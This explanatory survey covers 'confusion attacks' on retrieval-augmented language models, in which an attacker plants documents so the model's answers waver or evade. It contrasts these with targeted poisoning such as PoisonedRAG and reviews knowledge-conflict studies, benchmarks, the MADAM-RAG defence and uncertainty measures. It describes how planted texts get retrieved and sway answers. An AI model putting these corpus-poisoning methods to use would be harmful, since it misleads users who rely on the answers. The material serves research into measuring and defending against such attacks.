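# Confusion attacks on language models: conflicting sources that make answers vague or contradictory

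## What a confusion attack is

Many chatbots and search engines fetch documents that seem relevant to a question. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write more of it, then composes an answer from them. Suppose a user asks such a system who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. If the documents are accurate, the system answers that Sam Altman does. If an attacker has added documents, the system may name Tim Cook because the attacker planted that name. It may also reply "I don't know", describe how accounts of OpenAI's leadership differ without settling on anyone, or name Altman the first time it is asked and Cook the next.

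In a confusion attack, the attacker adds material to a corpus, the body of documents a model draws on, to make the model's answers vague or contradictory. Targeted poisoning, such as planting Tim Cook's name, instead means tampering with a corpus to get one answer or stance the attacker has chosen. A plain "I don't know" is a hard failure, and the user can see at once that something went wrong.

Sources sometimes disagree, and a system that presented a live dispute as settled would mislead its users. An indecisive answer alone is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The sign of an attack is that the same system answers firmly and correctly from the clean corpus but indecisively from the altered one.

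### How a RAG system works, and where outsiders can write

Answering from fetched documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A research team at Facebook introduced it in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Without retrieved documents, a model can draw only on its training data, and it tends to fill the gaps with plausible falsehoods.

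Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. These vectors form the index. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it into a vector too and returns the *k* passages whose vectors are closest, where *k* is often five in experiments. Some systems then use another model to re-order the candidates. Finally, the generator, which is the language model itself, receives the question and those *k* passages and writes a reply, drawing on both the passages and what it learned in training.

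For a question *q* and a corpus *D*, the retriever returns a set of passages *R*(*q*, *D*) and the generator writes the answer *y* = *G*(*q*, *R*(*q*, *D*)). The attacker changes only *D*, by adding a set of texts *P*.

Adding texts to a retrieval corpus can be easy. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, list Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites among the public sources of such corpora, and strangers write much of the content on these sites. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, add that an attacker could publish fake news, build websites for the purpose, or edit a company's private files as an insider. They also cite an earlier estimate, which they consider conservative, that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Zou and colleagues point out that tampering with a model's training data instead is hard when the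 model comes from a large company such as Google or Meta.

Studies differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, and they don't all mean the same thing by "black-box". For Arzanipour and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot see inside the system but can ask it questions and read the replies. In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the system either. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) restricts the attacker further, allowing only one document of at most 100 words and no access to the rest of the corpus. All these attackers can write to the corpus, which is enough for many purposes.

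An added text can do harm only if the retriever selects it for the question and it then influences what the generator writes. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In their comparison of several attacks, texts that merely repeated the question filled every retrieved slot but produced the attacker's answer for only 3 per cent of questions on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual queries. Persuasive false texts with nothing added to attract the retriever succeeded for 69 per cent, though the retriever selected only about half of them. On HotpotQA, another question set, persuasive texts of the same kind were similar enough to the questions to be retrieved without such additions, and they succeeded every time.

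In targeted poisoning, the generation condition is that the generator must state the attacker's answer. The condition for a confusion attack is weaker, because the added text only has to make the generator's answers vague or contradictory.

### PoisonedRAG, the reference case of targeted poisoning

Most later work on poisoned retrieval uses PoisonedRAG as a baseline. Its attacker picks a question and a false answer (the Tim Cook example comes from this paper), then has a language model write several short texts that support the false answer. Each text has one part that resembles the question, so that the retriever will select it, and another that makes the false claim. The formal objective is to maximise the share of chosen questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer.

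In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues added five texts for each of 100 questions to a corpus of 2,681,468 clean passages. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97 per cent of the questions. Without the added texts, it had answered 70 per cent correctly. Across eight language models, the black-box attack succeeded on 88 to 97 per cent of the Natural Questions items.

These figures come from models that date from 2023 or before, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, although the paper appeared at a security conference in August 2025. Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack in *Prevented is Not Protected*, with the newer Llama 3 8B as their main model. With five planted passages, 96 of 100 answers to HotpotQA questions still contained the attacker's answer. With one planted passage, 60 did, but an automatic judge classified only 35 as endorsing it. Zhurekbay and colleagues tried five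 single-document attacks, including a one-text version of PoisonedRAG, on eight models from four vendors, and found that success depended heavily on the combination of attack and model. The 97 per cent figure shows that a handful of texts could override a corpus of millions, but it is a poor guide to how often the same attack would work on the leading models of late 2026.

In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, the attacker added five texts and the retriever returned five, so the generator usually received only planted text. Any conflict was then between the documents and the model's own training, not among the documents. When the retriever returned more than five passages, clean ones came in alongside the planted ones and the attack weakened. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) probably overstates the case in claiming that PoisonedRAG works only while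 the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The attack still succeeded 41 per cent of the time when the retriever returned fifty passages, about five of them planted, although many of the other forty-five may not have contained the correct answer.

The attack success rate is the share of tested questions on which an attack produces its intended outcome. It doesn't distinguish between correct answers, refusals and muddled answers in the remaining 59 per cent of cases. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that a defence can bring the rate close to zero by refusing most questions, and that none of the papers it reviews reports the share of refusals.

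A confused reply can also be counted as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply, so "some sources say Cook, others Altman" would count. They got similar totals when they checked by hand, so the rule made little difference in their own experiments. It was more misleading when Dahal and Xiong tested a defence that weighs the retrieved evidence. Simple text matching suggested that the defence had caused 20 new successful attacks, but when they read the replies, they found that 14 of the 20 mentioned the false answer only to question or reject the evidence for it.

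Other studies classify unclear answers differently. The automatic judge in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) counts a hedged endorsement as an endorsement and "I don't know" as a rejection, and has a separate label for ambiguous replies. A targeted attack can also produce indecision as a by-product. *PURPOSE* (2026), which presents an attack on systems built to resolve conflicts between sources, describes outputs that shift into hedging. In 6 of its 15 test settings, the rates for correct answers and successful attacks add up to more than 100 per cent, which can only happen if some replies contained both the correct answer and the attacker's.

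### Two methods and two effects

An attacker can make a model's answers indecisive by creating a real contradiction between documents. The corpus already holds passages that name Altman; the attacker adds passages that name Cook, and the generator receives some of each. Researchers call this inter-context conflict, and *SafeRAG* (2025) is one benchmark that injects it. The attack depends on the generator receiving enough of both kinds of passage. If the planted passages crowd out the original ones, no contradiction remains and the attack becomes targeted poisoning. If too few planted passages reach the generator, it still gives the correct answer.

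An attacker can instead assert a conflict by planting a single document that says the sources disagree or the record is unclear, whether or not this is true. This requires no other planted documents and no particular balance among the retrieved passages, but it works only if the generator relies on the document's claim about other sources, which may not exist.

A document can assert a conflict without being a confusion attack. The DenialRAG attack of Zhurekbay and colleagues also puts a dispute into one short document, which names the correct answer, denies it, and explains why the attacker's answer should replace it. When they removed the parts of the attack one at a time, the denial mattered most. DenialRAG is targeted poisoning because the document resolves the dispute in the attacker's favour, whereas a confusion attack would leave it unresolved.

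The effects also differ. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question with the same documents can produce different answers. PoisonedRAG remained effective when Zou and colleagues increased this randomness, as expected when nearly every retrieved passage supports the same name. When the passages are divided, the system may answer Altman in some runs and Cook in others, without expressing doubt in any of them. A user who asks only once can't notice the inconsistency, though two users who compare their answers might.

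The other effect is steady evasion. The system gives much the same reply on every run, well written and on topic but noncommittal. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this soft failure in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, and they suspect that users will blame it on gaps in the documents. Anyone can see the vagueness in a single reply, but it is hard to tell that somebody caused it. A researcher who asked the question twenty times and counted the different answers would detect the wavering system but rate the evasive one as consistent, so a study that measures only one effect can miss the other.

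The definitions don't tie either method to a particular effect. Real contradiction could plausibly lead to wavering and asserted conflict to evasion, but a model that receives two contradictory passages may well report the disagreement every time.

### The name

"Confusion attack" is not an established term for using conflicting sources to make a model's answers vague or contradictory, and recent papers use the phrase for other things. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2025) alters images so that models which read pictures become as uncertain as possible about the next word they will write. The attack does not involve a corpus, and commercial models usually responded with confident nonsense, which is nearly the opposite of an evasive answer. For example, GPT-5.1 described a football match when shown a distorted screenshot of a web page. The "Confusion-Inducing Attacks"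 in *Retracing the Past* (2025) also raise a model's uncertainty, but they use specially chosen strings of text to make it reproduce passages from its training data.

The word "confusion" has an older use in software security. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes package confusion attacks, which trick programmers or their tools into installing a malicious package instead of the one they meant, for instance by giving it a name one letter away from the real one. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) is about RAG systems, but its title refers to the "confused deputy", a classic security problem in which an outsider gets a program to misuse privileges that the outsider lacks.

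The relevant research therefore appears under other names. Researchers who work on knowledge conflict study what a model does when its sources disagree with one another or with its training. Security researchers interested in refusals describe jamming and "blocker" documents, which they class as attacks on availability because the system stops being useful. They class targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity, since the system still works but gives false answers. A confusion attack can do both kinds of damage, because a model that consistently evades a question withholds the answer, and one that wavers sometimes gives a false one. Related work on opinion manipulation, including *Topic-FlipRAG*, aims to shift a model's stance across a whole topic.

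The "contradiction injection" test in *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) does not measure whether conflicting sources make a model's answers vague or contradictory, despite its name. Each altered document asserts a wrong answer that conflicts with what the model learned in training, which is called a context-memory conflict. The conditions that isolate this kind of damage exclude the clean documents from retrieval, so the model never sees the true and false versions together. The questions are also multiple-choice and scored only for accuracy, so a model that is undecided between two options must still pick one, and the score does not record its indecision.

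## How models answer when retrieved documents disagree

Suppose the retrieved documents support two answers, A (true) and B (false), and the model gives A with probability *p* and B otherwise. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance of the model's choice is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5. The chance that two runs give different answers is twice the variance, so it rises from 18 to 50 per cent as *p* falls from 0.9 to 0.5. This is only an illustration, since a real model can also name both answers or neither, but it shows why conflicting documents can make answers inconsistent. It also shows why adding more false text can weaken a confusion attack. If the added documents push *p* down to 0.1, the variance falls back to 0.09 and the model gives the false answer 90 per cent of the time.

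Many experiments would miss this effect because they use a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely option. It answers A on every run whether *p* is 0.51 or 0.99, so the measured variance is zero.

The instability can still appear when the input changes slightly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains this theoretically for conflicts between documents and training. The answer in the documents and the answer the model learned each have a score, and the model gives the one with the higher score. Both scores depend on which documents are present and in what order, so when they are close, a small rearrangement can change the answer. A tester who repeats the same input would see a stable system, while users who phrase the question differently can retrieve slightly different passages and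 get different answers.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, recorded both the probabilities and the final answers. The study's GroupQA dataset has 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, with about nine web passages for each. Giving Llama-3.1-70B all the passages flipped its answer on 12.1 per cent of the questions. The average probability it gave "yes" barely changed, from 0.681 without passages to 0.688 with them, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

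### What tips the balance

The number of documents on each side affects a model's answer, though models don't always follow the majority. The four models in Naphade's main comparison gave the answer that most of the passages supported on 68 to 73 per cent of questions. *Task Matters* (2025) summarises earlier work that found the same "majority bias".

Repetition can also change a model's answer when it adds no new evidence. Naphade gave models up to ten passages that all opposed their initial answer. The passages either came from different sources or were rewordings of a single passage. Passages from different sources changed the answer on 63 to 68 per cent of questions, and rewordings changed it on 70 to 77 per cent, although slightly more rewordings were needed.

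A confusion attack usually leaves the original passages in place, so the test in which the model already had one passage on each side is more relevant. In that test, the models changed their answers less often and needed more added text to do so. Llama-3.1-70B also began to discount the rewordings, but smaller models didn't do so reliably. These experiments don't show how *p* changes as the balance shifts from, say, five against one to three against three, because they didn't ask the same question many times at each ratio.

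Order matters too, but studies disagree about which position has the advantage. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on ContextConflict, a dataset they built of 5,781 tasks with conflicting evidence. For the summarising tasks, they estimated each passage's contribution by calculating how much less likely the model's reply became without it, averaged over different combinations of the other passages. Earlier passages contributed more in all seven models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage accounted for 69 per cent of the total on tasks about people who share a name, compared with about a third under an even split. Shuffling the passages did not remove the bias.

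The effect on a yes/no choice seems to be smaller. Naphade reports that Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its initial answer when the passage supporting it came first. *MillStone* (2025), a paper on how open-minded models are, reports that the earlier ConflictBank experiments found that larger models favoured later evidence. Which position models favour may well depend on the model and the task.

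The evidence that prior knowledge affects a model's answer is clearer. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, then showed each model its own answer followed by one sentence from a "new source" that contradicted it. Llama 4 Maverick switched to the new answer on 84.6 per cent of questions about obscure subjects but only 53.8 per cent of questions about the most popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. The other four models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, also switched less often when the facts were better known.

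Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the contradicting sentence 99.1 per cent of the time when it had not answered first, and 85.1 per cent of the time when it had. In a separate test, telling the models to answer from their own knowledge cut their acceptance of the document from nearly 100 per cent to between 6 and 71 per cent.

This single-author preprint tests one document against a model's memory. Jeripity Venkata argues that two conflicting documents produce much the same contest, because the model favours the one that matches its memory, but the paper cites other studies for this and doesn't test it. *Task Matters* describes a consistent finding, that a model is more likely to keep the answer it would give without documents if that answer appears anywhere in them. In a confusion attack on a well-known fact, that answer usually appears, so the model should be hard to confuse. With an obscure fact,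 one false passage may be enough to make the model give the false answer outright, instead of the vague or contradictory answer the attacker wants.

Larger models may also be harder to sway. Naphade fitted a curve to results from ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and on that curve a tenfold increase in size reduces the shift in probability by about a fifth. I would not rely on the exact figure, because the shifts reported for two of the main models nearly equal the net change in their average probabilities, which suggests that increases and decreases cancelled out here too.

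The evidence on wording is weaker. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. In one, researchers swapped a wrong name into an existing passage, and models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 per cent of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent, newly written passages, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. The results probably differ because the rest of a passage with a swapped name still fits the original name, which makes the false claim less believable. Confident language made models follow a document more often in controlled tests, but had almost no relation to what they did with real documents.

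### RAGStress and contradiction inside one document

In RAGStress, their October 2026 benchmark, Yang and colleagues varied how confidently a contradicting claim was stated. The main text describes the contradiction condition as a conflict between the document and the model's training, but the appendix shows that the document keeps the original correct answer and adds a statement asserting a different one. The model therefore sees both answers in one document rather than two. A separate condition silently replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

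The table gives the percentage of 700 multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly. The last two columns are averages over three levels of severity.

| Model | No documents | Clean documents | Contradiction added | Answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 51.0 | 52.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 89.2 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 65.0 | 50.4 |
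| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 42.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 31.7 | 27.2 |

Four of the five models did worse with a self-contradictory document than with no document at all. Opus 4.6 lost only about 10 points from its clean score, so a large drop isn't inevitable. Keeping the correct answer in the document helped every model except Sonnet 4.

Because these scores don't measure indecision, Sonnet 4's 51 per cent could mean that *p* was about 0.5 on every question, or that the model was certain on every question and right about half the time. Only repeated runs could distinguish these cases.

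Sonnet 4 scored 41.1 per cent when the contradicting statement was moderately assertive, lower than when it was hedged (55.7 per cent) or bold (56.1 per cent). Three other models also scored lowest at the moderate level, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. A language model set the levels of assertiveness and no human checked them, so the pattern may reflect how that model wrote the statements.

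RAGStress also has a condition in which the retriever can return clean or altered versions of a document. About 79 per cent of the retrieved passages were altered, yet the models scored between 74.7 and 95.0 per cent. This condition is closer to a real corpus with conflicting documents, but many of the altered versions had only typing errors or irrelevant padding and often still contained the correct answer.

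### Reporting a disagreement and failing to answer

Reporting a disagreement may be the correct response. Yang, Liu and colleagues distinguish conflicts that a model should resolve from those it should report. If one source is out of date, contains misinformation or rests on faulty reasoning, the model should work out the right answer. If the sources hold different opinions, describe different people with the same name or give different levels of detail, it should present them all fairly. Even in the first group, some logic questions have premises that lead to opposite conclusions, and the dataset counts "uncertain" as the right answer to those.

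Models often detect a conflict without handling it well. In Naphade's tests, models identified contradictions among the passages about 90 per cent of the time. Yang, Liu and colleagues found signs of most kinds of conflict in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, though hardly any when news articles differed only in emphasis. But GPT-5, the best of their seven models, was right only 61.5 per cent of the time on questions with misinformation in the evidence. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

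A model fails to answer when it declines a question that it could answer unaided or that the evidence answers. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) tested Gemma3-27B on trivia questions that it could answer unaided, adding a document on a similar subject that didn't support the answer. The version trained to follow instructions declined to answer 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for the version without that training. When the document was on an unrelated subject, the instruction-trained version declined 97.6 per cent of the time.

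These documents didn't contradict anything, so the experiment doesn't test conflict, but it shows that text in the prompt can stop a model from giving an answer it has learned. Yeh and Li also found that one relevant document can keep a model's internal state fairly steady when others are irrelevant. This suggests that only adding irrelevant documents would have less effect while the original passages are still being retrieved.

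### RAMDocs

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset in which a model has to report some disagreements and resolve others in the same reply. One example asks when Michael Jordan was born. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and 1998, which is false. A good reply gives the first two years, says whom each belongs to, and leaves out the third. A reply that said only that sources disagree about when Jordan was born would be true but would not answer the question.

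The dataset, RAMDocs, has 500 such questions, drawn from an earlier collection, AmbigDocs. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents. Wang and colleagues found these documents through a web search and cut them into passages of up to 100 words. They then gave each question up to two documents in which a wrong name or figure replaced the correct one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. The average question comes with 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer.

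A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and none of the false ones. In the Jordan example, a reply with only 1963 scores zero, and so does one that lists all three years. Evasive replies also score zero, so a low score alone can't distinguish a model that evades the question from one that omits valid answers or includes false ones.

When the models received all the documents at once, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct scored 32.60 per cent, GPT-4o-mini 25.00 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 20.60. Without documents, all three scored below 6 per cent, partly because they tended to give only one answer to an ambiguous question.

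Two further tests with Llama3.3-70B-Instruct changed the balance of the documents. In the first, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers and removed all misinformation and noise. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. As support became more uneven, the score fell by up to 8 per cent, which the researchers attributed to the model dropping the answer with less support. Uneven support can therefore lead a model to omit a valid answer even when every document is accurate.

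In the second test, each of the two valid answers had one document, and the researchers added one, two or three documents supporting the same false answer. The score fell by 46 per cent. This is the closest RAMDocs comes to a poisoning attack. The model may have adopted the false answer, as in targeted poisoning, or listed it beside the valid ones, which would be closer to confusion. Readers can't tell which from the score, because the strict scoring counts both as wrong.

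### MADAM-RAG

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to handle such conflicts, called MADAM-RAG. It gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, which is a copy of the same language model that sees only the question and that one document. This stops three documents with the same claim from drowning out a fourth before anyone has considered it. The process then runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question from its own document.
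2. Another copy of the model, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent reads the aggregator's answer and explanation, and either keeps or revises its own.
4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

In the Jordan example, the agents that answered 1963 and 1956 can both keep their answers, because the debate shows they are describing different people. The agent that answered 1998 is describing the same basketball player as the agent that answered 1963, and should fail to defend its date.

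The researchers compared this method with simply giving the model all the documents at once, and with Astute RAG, which sorts the documents and the model's own knowledge into groups that agree and answers from the most reliable group. They used three datasets: RAMDocs; AmbigDocs, where the model must give several valid answers; and FaithEval, where the documents conflict but only one answer is correct. The scores are percentages.

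| Model | Dataset | Plain | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B-Instruct | FaithEval | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| | AmbigDocs | 54.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| | RAMDocs | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | FaithEval | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| | AmbigDocs | 41.2 | 39.8 | 52.7 |
| | RAMDocs | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FaithEval | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| | AmbigDocs | 51.5 | 15.0 | 63.0 |
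| | RAMDocs | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG came first in every comparison, but the paper's headline gains for Llama3.3-70B-Instruct use different baselines. On AmbigDocs, the headline gain of 11.40 points is over Astute RAG, and MADAM-RAG beat the plain method by only 4 points. On FaithEval, the headline gain of 15.80 points is over the plain method, and MADAM-RAG beat Astute RAG by 6 points.

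A system built to settle on one answer can also get worse at reporting legitimate differences between documents. With GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG raised the score on FaithEval, which tests whether a system rejects falsehoods, from 21 to 34 per cent, but cut the score on AmbigDocs, which tests whether it reports legitimate differences, from 51.5 to 15 per cent.

On RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG scored highest with Llama3.3-70B-Instruct, at 34.40 per cent. This was 1.8 points above the plain method, a difference of nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the gain was 5.8 points. A separate analysis with the Llama model found that after three rounds, about 69 per cent of the individual answers in MADAM-RAG's replies were correct. All three models date from 2024, and stronger ones might debate better. MADAM-RAG's score fell as the researchers added more false documents,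 though it stayed ahead of the other two methods. It has since been the target of attacks designed to exploit the debate itself.

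## Measuring vague and contradictory answers

Accuracy scores like those in RAGStress and RAMDocs don't measure indecision, so a study of confusion attacks also has to measure how much the answers vary between runs and how firmly each reply commits to an answer. Researchers have developed several measures of variation, mostly to catch plausible falsehoods that a model has invented, but these show little about how firmly a reply commits.

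### Entropy over words and over meanings

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The token-level predictive entropy at step *t* is

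*e*ₜ = −Σ *P*ₜ(*v*) ln *P*ₜ(*v*)

where *P*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v*, given the prompt and the reply so far, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. To score a whole reply, researchers usually take the average or the maximum of *e*ₜ over its tokens.

This measure needs only one reply, so it takes little compute, but it counts uncertainty about wording the same as uncertainty about facts. A model that gives similar probabilities to "Sam" and "Tim" as the first name of OpenAI's chief executive can score the same as one that gives similar probabilities to two ways of opening the same sentence. Averaging over a long reply also dilutes the uncertainty about the name, because the tokens that follow from it, such as "Cook" after "Tim", are almost certain.

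Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define it as

*SE*(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c* | *x*) ln *P*(*c* | *x*)

where *x* is the prompt, including any retrieved documents, and each *c* is a group of possible replies with the same meaning. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the combined probability of the replies in that group. Their illustration is a question about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, the entropy over the three wordings is 0.94 nats, but the entropy over the two meanings is only 0.33.

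Nobody can list every possible reply, so researchers estimate semantic entropy from a sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, do it in three steps:

1. They ask the same question ten times at a temperature of 1, so that the replies can differ.
2. They group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and another language model makes that judgement.
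3. They calculate each group's share of the total probability and put the shares into the formula.

Some commercial systems don't provide their probabilities. For these, a version called discrete semantic entropy uses each group's share of the ten replies instead. It performed about as well as the original and requires only the replies, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial RAG system.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, using six models and five question sets. They report AUROC, the chance that a measure gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes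 when they had them. The models therefore answered from memory, and the result may not carry over to RAG.

### What ten replies can and cannot show

Suppose a system answers the question about OpenAI's leadership ten times. If nine replies name Altman and one names Cook, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. If five name Altman, four name Cook and one names somebody else, it is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.94. But if all ten replies say "sources disagree", they have the same meaning, so the entropy is 0, just as it is when all ten name Altman.

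An attack that makes a system evade consistently can therefore lower the entropy. If a system's answers split 9/1 on the clean corpus and it evades the question every time on the altered one, the entropy falls from 0.33 to 0, which looks like an improvement. A study needs a separate score for commitment, such as the share of replies that endorse a definite answer. The table gives both scores for several sets of ten replies, along with the share of replies that decline to answer.

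| Ten replies | Semantic entropy (nats) | Commit to an answer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Altman | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 Cook | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9 Altman, 1 Cook | 0.33 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 Altman, 4 Cook, 1 other name | 0.94 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 Altman, 5 "sources disagree" | 0.69 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 "sources disagree" | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 "I don't know" | 0 | 0% | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in accuracy, so a study must also record accuracy to distinguish a healthy system from one under a completely successful targeted attack.

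Commitment needs a careful definition, because a reply can contain two answers and still be committed. In the RAMDocs example about two men named Michael Jordan, a reply that gives each man's birth year should count as committed.

The grouping step can also go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some replies dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998. The method put them in separate groups and so overestimated the uncertainty, when there was hardly any. Hedged replies are likely to cause more such errors, because it isn't obvious whether "Altman" and "probably Altman, though some sources name Cook" mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model by hand on 300 replies and found it 92.7 per cent accurate on one question set and 95.5 per cent on another, but those questions mostly had short factual answers.

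Ten replies are also a small sample. If a model names Altman 90 per cent of the time, all ten replies will agree in about 35 per cent of tests, giving a measured entropy of 0. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 replies were often enough to predict errors, but they were ranking thousands of questions, and showing that the answers to a single question have become unstable takes more replies.

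Long replies are harder to measure because two paragraphs can agree on some points and differ on others. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. A version of this method could locate the disputed part of a long RAG answer, but it requires many more model calls.

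### Contradiction, refusal, confidence and judges

Other measures examine one reply at a time. A checker can split a reply into claims and use an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, to look for claims that can't both be true. This would detect a reply that names both Altman and Cook as the current chief executive. It would not flag "some sources name Altman and others Cook", which is consistent as a description of the sources. It would also miss a contradiction between runs, such as a system naming Altman in one and Cook in the next, because each reply is consistent on its own.

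The abstention rate is the share of replies that decline to answer. It detects hard failure and is simple to calculate, but it is easy to misread because a system can evade every question without refusing any. Researchers who study evasive replies have proposed an Answer Utility Score to address this problem. The section on refusal and evasion describes the score.

Stated confidence is the model's own report of how sure it is. A model that replies "sources disagree" might be 95 per cent confident in that statement, but that number wouldn't show whether it can name the chief executive. Shin, Cha and Lee (2026) argue in *ERA* that a single confidence score in RAG can't separate a model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the evidence. Attackers can also try to manipulate stated confidence directly, as a later section describes.

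Farquhar and colleagues tested a measure similar to stated confidence. They showed a model several of its own answers, asked whether its main answer was true, and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". This method had an average AUROC of 0.698, well below semantic entropy's 0.790. But it seemed to improve with model size, and the largest model in that comparison was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so the gap may well be smaller for current models.

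A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's replies, is the most practical way to measure commitment. It can recognise a fluent reply that avoids the question. Its results depend on its instructions. The judge in *Cordon-MAS* counts hedged endorsements as endorsements, which would hide much of the effect of a confusion attack. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) separates direct answers, answers that acknowledge a conflict, and abstentions, and a judge could use the same three labels. A judge that grades each reply separately can't detect variation between runs, so its labels have to be combined with a measure of that variation.

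### How uncertainty scores behave when documents are added

Uncertainty measures designed for models answering from memory can give odd results when the prompt includes documents. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five rules, called axioms, for how an uncertainty score should change when a model receives documents. Each compares the model's answer without documents to its answer with them.

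| Axiom | Answer | Documents | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | stays the same | support it | fall |
| 2. Negatively consistent | stays the same | contradict it | rise |
| 3. Positively changed | changes | support the new answer, contradict the old | fall |
| 4. Negatively changed | changes | support the old answer, contradict the new | rise |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | stays the same | are unrelated | stay about the same |

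For example, a model may answer that Manchester United's stadium is Wembley and give the same answer after it receives a document that names Old Trafford. Under axiom 2, its uncertainty should rise.

The researchers tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters on about 3,000 questions from each of three question sets, NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA. They sampled ten replies per question and calculated seven scores. Two were predictive entropy, here measured over whole replies, and semantic entropy. Two more were versions of these that use a method called MARS to give extra weight to important words. The last three, EigV, ECC and Deg, ignore probabilities and measure how similar the sampled replies are to one another.

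All seven scores satisfied axiom 3, and most satisfied axiom 1. Axiom 2 requires the score to rise, but with Llama 2 and documents from an ordinary retriever, every score fell on every question set, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

The results for axiom 4 were more varied. With Llama 2, semantic entropy fell on NQ-open and PopQA, and the three similarity scores fell on all three sets. Predictive entropy satisfied the axiom on TriviaQA, rising from 0.889 to 1.364 with one retriever. But with the same set and retriever, it also rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.743, when the model kept a correct answer, which breaks axiom 1. A little of the rise under axiom 4 may therefore come simply from adding a document.

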